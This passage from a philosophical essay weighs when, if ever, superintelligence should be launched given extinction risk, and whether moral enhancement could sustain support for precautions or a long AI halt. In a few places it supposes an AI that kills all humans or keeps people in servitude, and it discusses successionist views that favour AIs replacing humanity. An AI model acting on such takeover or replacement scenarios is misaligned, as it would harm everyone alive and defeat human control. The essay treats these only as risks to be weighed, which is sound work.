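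A patient also decides for herself whether to accept the risk of an operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. There is no sign of such a majority, and in the Public First survey described earlier, more Americans favoured a pause than wanted development to continue.

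A defender of an early launch could reply that a long ban also needs consent, because some old and sick people who would gladly take the risk would die as a result of the ban. This is a fair point, but denying the dying a possible rescue is different from exposing people to a new danger they have refused to accept. Small children and the unborn cannot vote on either choice.

How the calculation treats survivors is a further difficulty. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone would then be no worse than one certain to kill 1.6 billion people and spare the other 6.4 billion. In the simplest calculation, even a launch that killed 97% of people would be about as good as no launch, because the remaining 3% would live so long.

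Few people would agree to kill 1.6 billion others so that the rest could live for centuries. Anyone who cares about humanity's survival should find the gamble even worse, because the killing would at least leave survivors to carry on. Jones makes a similar point about his own model. He says many people would not treat the death of a tenth of humanity as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that this could justify a lower limit on risk. The killing might seem so horrible because choosing victims is worse than letting everyone face the same danger, but that does not make the gamble acceptable.

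The comparison with surgery also works only if the patient has no other treatment. If medicine or more limited AI could slow ageing, people alive today could wait much longer for superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people who become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years might prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer. But he does not estimate how likely such an advance is, and his main results assume that it will not happen. Even a modest chance of it would give the young a reason to wait.

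His models also treat death as the worst possible result. But a powerful AI, or a few people controlling one, might keep others alive in misery or servitude. A person who expected a bad launch to leave her in that condition would have a selfish reason to be more careful, and a very long life would make her prospects worse.

### Is delay a harm to the living?

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that delay harms people alive now. If a law holds back a cancer drug that would have saved a patient, she dies because of the law, and it would not comfort her to hear that she was losing only a possible benefit. These supporters compare a government that stops AI companies from speeding up medical research to a gunman who stops a surgeon from finishing an operation.

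Their opponents answer that failing to help someone is not the same as harming her. If a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, nobody says she killed the patients. The gunman is the better comparison for a ban, since a government would enforce it. But a surgeon normally endangers only the patient. If his operation had a one-in-five chance of blowing up the hospital, the police should stop him, even if the patient would die without it. Supporters of speed are right to count the deaths a delay would cause, but we also need to know whether the launch would cause more. Their argument is much stronger if the risk is 1% than if it is 20%.

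*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes a deeper disagreement over whether AI requires a different kind of analysis from housing, medicine or even war. Many effective altruists think it does, because AI could end humanity. The essay traces this belief to "Astronomical Waste" (2003), also by Nick Bostrom.

### How much could the unborn demand?

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom took the impersonal view that he sets aside in his new paper. He argued that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk. Parfit estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years. If civilisation could last that long, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save ten million years of it on average, which makes a delay of 39 years trivial in comparison.

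The same reasoning can justify terrible sacrifices. Haggstrom quotes a later paper in which Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. Counting only people alive today, such a reduction would save about 80 lives on average. If it were worth 100 million, a government could justify letting a large country's population die to achieve it. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy.

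The cost-benefit test that Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept would rule out such sacrifices. Another reply is that a person can have a strong duty to protect the future without treating it as a sum of lives. She might refuse to sacrifice living people for a tiny reduction in extinction risk but still support a long delay to avoid a 20% risk.

The case for delay does not depend on an enormous future population. The rule of waiting until the risk is about 1% is the same whether the future would contain a trillion people or ten billion. The rule requires caring mainly about whether humanity survives, not about how large it becomes.

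The numbers do matter when protecting the future takes money away from the living, as a refuge would. Suppose a refuge for 1,000 people costs $1 billion and there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone outside it. On average, the refuge would save ten people alive today. If each life is valued at $7 million, that benefit is worth $70 million, so neither self-interest nor impartial concern for the living would justify building it. But if the survivors had an even chance of rebuilding civilisation, the refuge would halve the risk of extinction. That would be well worth the money to someone who cared enough about future generations, or who was attached to humanity itself. A refuge would be less useful against a hostile AI, which might find it, than against a pandemic.

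### Should impartial concern include AI?

Someone who cares about everyone impartially might also have to care about AI systems, if they can be happy or suffer. She would then have less reason to fear a launch that killed all humans but left a flourishing civilisation of AIs. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, this might not even be an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life originating on Earth would survive. Haggstrom calls people who favour such a replacement AI successionists, and notes that Bostrom does not take their side.

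Suppose, in the simplified calculation, that someone cares only about the long-term future and thinks a world of AIs would be half as good as one in which humanity survived. A fatal launch would then lose only half of the future's value, so she would launch at a risk of 2% instead of 1%. If she thought the AI world would be 90% as good, she would launch at a risk of 10%, after 16 years. If she thought it would be 98% as good, she would launch almost immediately, with an even chance of killing everyone alive, whereas a selfish person would want to wait much longer.

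She could still object to the killing itself. Many people who care about everyone impartially also believe it is wrong to kill some people to benefit others, even if the others are more numerous or happier. Someone with Scheffler's attachment to humanity would also object to the replacement itself, as with the new species in the earlier example, but someone who counts only happiness would not.

Her best reason for caution may be that nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy, or whether an AI that had killed everyone would create anything of value. If that AI had no experiences at all, replacing humanity with it would destroy everything she cares about. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, spending another ten years on these questions would lower humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point.

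## What each answer implies for moral enhancement

How long people will wait for a safer technology depends partly on whom they care about, which moral enhancement could change. Whether we need that change to survive depends on what is missing from the current response to existential risk. For each view, the table lists the change that would help and the evidence that would show it had failed.

| View | Disposition to change | Whose disposition | What would show failure |
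|---|---|---|---|
| People need more impartial concern | Altruism that grows with the number of people at risk, and a sense of justice | Enough voters to pass laws, and the people who control dangerous technology | People feel more sympathy for strangers but will not pay more to protect them |
| Self-interest is enough | Accurate belief about risk, prudence and trustworthiness | Voters, and the leaders of rival companies and states | People who understand the danger still race, or vote against an enforced levy |
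| Attachment is enough | Readiness to act on concern that people already have | Voters and officials, especially when later generations cannot undo the decision | People say they want humanity to last but decide as before, or put their nation's victory first |

### How large a change, and in how many people?

Persson and Savulescu want to bring most people's capacity for altruism closer to that of the most altruistic people. In theory, a much smaller change could be enough. Giving each stranger less than 1% of the weight one gives oneself was enough to justify a gift to the catastrophe fund, and people who control a dangerous technology need to give strangers far less weight than that. Each of the 10,000 employees in the earlier example would gain $5 million from an early release that cost the rest of the world an expected $80 trillion. An employee would oppose the release if she gave each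 stranger more than one sixteen-millionth of the weight she gives herself.

Nearly everyone would claim to care more than that. If the employees still wanted the release, it would probably be because they doubted the risk or because their concern for one person did not scale up to eight billion. A drug that made them ten times as sympathetic to each person they met might not change either of these. Persson and Savulescu hope for treatments that would strengthen concern, but they expect none soon that would spread it more evenly.

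Stronger concern for family and friends can leave less for everyone else. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (Ahlskog, 2017) treats time, money and effort as a fixed stock that a person divides between herself, her family and friends, and everyone else. Suppose she divides 100 hours in proportion to how much she cares about each, and now spends 60 on herself, 30 on family and friends and 10 on everyone else. If her concern for family and friends doubles, they get about 46 hours and everyone else gets about 8. If her self-interest halves instead, family and friends get about 43 hours and everyone else gets about 14.

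Ahlskog cites some evidence for this pattern. The drug MDMA increases empathy towards friends but apparently not towards strangers, and the hormone oxytocin seems to make people more cooperative within their group and more spiteful towards outsiders. He would therefore weaken self-interest, perhaps through meditation or psychedelic drugs, which seem to make people feel less separate from the rest of the world. In two studies, people who had practised mindfulness for a few weeks were more likely to give up a chair to someone who needed it.

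Giving up a chair is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI. Weakening self-interest could also backfire, because the rival developers in the earlier example are careful because they want to stay alive. They would become more careful only if the treatment weakened their desire to win more than their desire to live.

*On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* explains that Persson and Savulescu also want to strengthen the sense of justice, partly to correct the favouritism in altruism. But making people keener to do what they think is just does not tell them what is just. Two developers who each believe humanity would suffer under the other might race harder if they cared more about justice.

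Glannon (2018), in *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem*, argues that moral enhancement would require most people to take part and the drugs to have similar effects in most people's brains. Passing a law takes less, because if 45% of voters already support a precaution, persuading another 6% would give it a majority.

The few who want to kill millions are a harder case. If there are 8,000 of them and a treatment reaches 90%, 800 remain untreated, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ahlskog says his proposal would not solve this problem, because it works by giving more influence to good motives that a person already has.

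### If people already have the motives they need

If self-interest is enough, much of the work of reducing existential risk doesn't require changing people's morals. In the race discussed earlier, better evidence about the risks was enough to make some developers more careful, even though their goals stayed the same.

Trustworthiness is a moral disposition that could be very valuable between rivals, but only if they can see it in each other. A president who took a drug that made him keep his promises would still have to convince foreign governments that he had taken it and that it worked, and letting them inspect his country's data centres would be simpler.

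Some philosophers would not call inspections and laws moral enhancement. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, uses the term for changes that will probably leave a person with better motives. *Rage against the authority machines*, a 2024 paper about AI systems that give moral advice, says that on such a definition rewards and punishments cannot by themselves make anyone a better moral agent. A scientist who locks up a virus because she fears prison is no better a person than before, but her neighbours are as safe as if she had done it out of love for them.

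In *Moral neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu consider second-order capacities, such as reasoning and self-control, more promising targets than first-order ones such as empathy. People use second-order capacities to regulate their feelings. These capacities would also help a selfish person protect herself against a danger twenty years away. But they serve bad aims as well as good ones, and a more prudent person may just become better at free riding.

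If attachment is enough, people already have the concern they need but do not act on it when they vote or work. Changing procedures might then be more useful than changing people's character. The philosopher Thomas Wells has argued in the magazine *Aeon* that future people's interests should have some influence on elections. A parliament could also require ministers to publish an estimate of how each major decision on AI or dangerous viruses would affect the risk of extinction.

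Strengthening people's attachments could do harm. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a 2017 review, warns that more empathy may improve people's behaviour towards their own group but also lead to harsher retaliation against others. A patriot who already favours a dangerous race for his country's sake might favour it more strongly if he loved his country more.

### Does the proposal defeat itself?

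Suppose a treatment would make people generous enough to give $5,000 a year each to protect others. The woman with two small children would be much safer if everyone else took it, but taking it herself would cost her $5,000 a year and add almost nothing to her safety. The same is true of everyone else, so if everyone is selfish, nobody takes it. Schlag (2019), in *The Tragedy of Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, concludes that Persson and Savulescu's argument is self-defeating, because the collective action problem that seems to make enhancement necessary also prevents people from carrying it out. Glannon likewise expects a voluntary programme to fail if enough people opt out.

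A law could require everyone to undergo moral enhancement. If the danger threatened voters themselves, a selfish voter might support this law for the same reason she would support a compulsory levy to fund precautions. But she could then vote for the levy directly, and nobody would need the enhancement. If the danger threatened only other people, she would have no selfish reason to vote for either. Enhancement therefore helps only if people would accept it while refusing the precautions it is supposed to make possible.

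Weakness of will could produce that combination. Persson and Savulescu reply to Schlag in *Biomedical moral enhancement* (2017) that people can be motivated enough to decide in advance to act well but fail to follow through once they feel the sacrifice involved. Someone might sincerely want to give up flying for the sake of later generations, know that she will book a flight in winter without help, and take a treatment in summer to strengthen her resolve.

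The reply shows that enhancement need not defeat itself, but the woman who wants to stop flying could also support a tax on flights that starts in two years. Many people who can commit to a treatment in advance can commit to a precaution in the same way. The treatment is better only if one decision replaces many later ones or it improves conduct that no inspector can see. Schlag suggests that enhancement's decisive advantage over other means might be that it is easier to enforce. A government can check whether someone has had an injection more easily than it can check everything she does for the next forty years. He still thinks that *Unfit for the Future* fails to justify enhancement, because it neglects the political conditions that any solution requires.

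People might also accept enhancement because it benefits them. The 2019 paper *Moral enhancement and the good life* distinguishes changes that leave the enhanced person better off from changes that leave her worse off. A selfish person has a reason to refuse only the second kind.

A comment on a blog post, Andersson's *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, describes how self-interest might lead people to accept moral enhancement. Banks, hospitals and police forces would prefer to hire enhanced people, so applicants would take the treatment to get the job. As more people took it, anyone who had refused would look suspicious. The treatment would also affect how enhanced people voted and raised their children.

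Another reader objected that employers may want loyalty and honesty, which can conflict with caring about everyone. A bank, for example, wants a cashier who won't steal from it, even to give the money to the poor. The job market might therefore produce the trustworthiness that helps self-interested people cooperate, but little of the impartial concern that Persson and Savulescu want.

Few people seem likely to volunteer without such rewards. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas mentions a survey that asked people which of nineteen traits they would be willing to enhance by biomedical means. They were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness, perhaps because they thought they were kind enough already or regarded kindness as too much a part of who they are to change.

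Andersson raises a different difficulty. If people are morally deficient, morally deficient people will design the programme and run the institution that supervises it. They cannot enhance themselves first, because that would also require a programme. He adds that if they are good enough to design the programme well, humanity does not need it.

One reader answered that the same argument would rule out moral education, since flawed parents and teachers provide it. People may usually judge well but sometimes fail with terrible results, and they could use their better judgement to guard against those failures. Andersson accepted the parallel with education but thought drugs riskier, partly because a student can stop listening to a lecture. His argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers to perfect humanity in one step, but it is much weaker against small, reversible changes that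 people can compare with what came before.

### Compulsory or voluntary?

In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement would be compulsory, reasoning that the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. Harris attacked making it "comprehensively mandatory", and Glannon objects that reducing harm in this way would deprive individuals of their freedom. Persson and Savulescu's *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017) argues that people have a duty to develop and use safe and cost-effective means of becoming more moral. People can have a duty that no law enforces, such as the duty to keep promises to friends.

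The God Machine is an imaginary computer that blocks decisions to commit atrocities. Its defenders argue that preventing harm to victims justifies the limits on freedom. Most people accept this reasoning about prisons, but a prison sentence follows a crime, while compulsory enhancement would alter millions of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow sees the threat to freedom in the power that enhancers would hold over the enhanced. He counts a person as unfree if others can interfere with her at will, even if they never do. By that definition, a citizen whose government could adjust her character would be unfree, however kindly it used the power. Sparrow also thinks that governments and others are much more likely to use such technology for ill than for good.

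In *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions*, Fabiano argues that changes to people's deeper desires, such as what they want to want, tend to reinforce themselves and become irreversible. A government that made everyone obedient in the name of morality might leave nobody wanting to undo the change. Since existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, a compulsory programme could then cause the kind of catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

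The philosopher Vojin Rakić argues for voluntary enhancement. He agrees with Persson and Savulescu that better reasoning alone is not enough, but he accuses those who want to make enhancement compulsory of a "survival-at-any-cost bias". He thinks freedom is so central to being human that survival without it would not be worth having. He suggests that states could offer volunteers benefits such as tax breaks, and that people would have another reason to volunteer if being moral tends to make them happier.

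Rakić overstates the threat to freedom if the compulsory treatment is mild, since compulsory schooling also shapes people's characters and leaves them free. The practical case for his view that enhancement should be voluntary is stronger. A voluntary programme that went wrong would leave a large part of humanity unaffected, and even limited uptake could matter, because a few per cent more support could be enough to pass a law. But a voluntary programme would do almost nothing about people who want to cause a catastrophe, because they would not volunteer.

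### Making some dangerous people worse

Émile Torres argues in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* that enhancement could increase the threat from some kinds of malicious people while reducing the threat from others. A gang that would release a virus for ransom might decide against it if its members felt more sympathy for their victims. But someone who thought life contained more suffering than happiness might conclude, out of sympathy, that the kindest act would be to end it for everyone. A stronger sense of justice could make a terrorist more determined to punish a nation he blamed for his people's misery.

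Suppose that some of the 8,000 dangerous people are callous and the rest believe they serve a moral cause. If enhancement halves the danger from each callous person and raises the danger from each believer by half, the total danger falls only if the callous outnumber the believers, and nobody knows whether they do. Enhancing other traits poses similar problems. Fabiano argues that even increased cooperation could harm groups, and plotters who trusted one another more might be harder to catch.

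Torres concludes that enhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. Voluntary enhancement looks bad in the example just given, because a believer who wanted to become more moral might sign up while a callous person stayed away. This counts against Rakić's proposal, but not decisively. A programme could screen volunteers, and one that strengthened reasoning and self-doubt along with sympathy might make some believers less sure of their cause.

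### Would enhancement come in time?

Persson and Savulescu are not confident that anyone will find safe and effective biomedical means of moral enhancement in the foreseeable future, even with enough money for research. If finding and testing a genetic treatment for altruism took 15 years, it would begin to affect elections after 35 years, when the first enhanced children were 20 and old enough to vote. It would begin to affect leadership after 55 years, since few of them would lead a government or a company before they were 40.

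A slow form of moral enhancement would be useless against a danger due within twenty years, such as the one that gives the woman with two small children a selfish reason to support a levy. If the danger were 35 years away, the treatment might come in time, but people now alive would receive just under a third of the years of life saved by preventing the catastrophe. Slow forms of enhancement are therefore most useful against the dangers that people have the least selfish reason to prevent. But the people who have to pay for the research are not yet enhanced, and they have little selfish reason to pay for protection that arrives so late.

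A drug for adults could work faster. Ahlskog reports experiments in which volunteers took psilocybin, the active ingredient of some psychedelic mushrooms, under careful supervision. Their behaviour changed for the better, including more altruism, and the changes were still present fourteen months later. Volunteers for such experiments may be unusually open to change, and it is unclear how the drug would affect an AI executive who disliked the idea.

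Testing would still take time and carry risks. Glannon points out that trials would need many healthy people, who might face unreasonable danger. If a drug seriously harmed one person in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Giving that drug to everyone in the world would seriously harm about 800,000 people. A trial of that size also could not show whether the drug prevented mass murder. If one person in a million wants to kill on a vast scale, the trial would have about a 3% chance of including even one such person.

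For near dangers, enhancement is at most a way to influence a small number of decision-makers, and laws, inspections and better evidence work faster. Irreversible choices are a partial exception to the argument from timing. A decision made ten years from now might cause a disaster fifty years later, when it would be too late for more generous people to prevent it. The concern has to exist by the time the decision is made, so it could come only from attachment or impartial concern that people already have.

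### Enhancement during a long halt to AI

A long halt to AI would give enhancement time to work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition to superintelligence.

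Someone who shares their near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone has a selfish reason to want the halt, because a launch would kill her too. She has much less reason to pay for the geniuses. If the first of them were born in ten years and started work at 30, the 40-year-old woman would be 80 when they started. Her five-year-old would be 45 and might still gain several decades of life from a safe launch, so love for her child could give her a reason to contribute.

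Her successors would face a harder choice if safety research went well. Suppose that the risk of a fatal launch began at 90% and fell by 5% a year, while about 0.8% of people died each year from ordinary causes. By the rule used earlier for launch dates, people who cared only about their own survival would want to end the halt after about 38 years, when the risk had fallen to 14%. People who cared only about humanity's survival, and who put the yearly risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1%, would continue it for about 77 years, until the risk was 2%. In the 39 years between these dates, about 2.4 billion people would die at today's rate, and a successful launch might have saved many of them.

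Self-interest could therefore start the halt but would not sustain it. Voters would have to keep renewing it for the people who came after them, out of attachment to humanity or impartial concern. Persson and Savulescu's proposal is most plausible here, because the halt requires wider concern and allows time to develop it. On the invented timetable above, the first children with enhanced altruism would begin to vote after 35 years, just before selfish support ran out. They would still be a small part of the electorate, so for some years the halt would depend on what other voters cared about.

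The halt might also delay moral enhancement. As *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* argues, finding biomedical means of moral enhancement depends on continued scientific progress, and a ban on advanced AI would remove a tool that could speed up the search. But ordinary research and education could continue, and a century would give even slow methods time to work.

The engineered geniuses raise the problem Persson and Savulescu began with in 2008, since greater intelligence would make them more capable of harm as well as good. Their own survival would give them some reason for caution. A thirty-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year, so even a selfish team of that age would want to wait until the risk had fallen to about 2%. They would become less patient as they aged, and they might want power as well as long lives. The rest of humanity would have to rely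 on their judgement of a technology it could not assess itself. The enhanced would therefore hold power over everyone else, whereas Sparrow worried about the power of enhancers over the enhanced.
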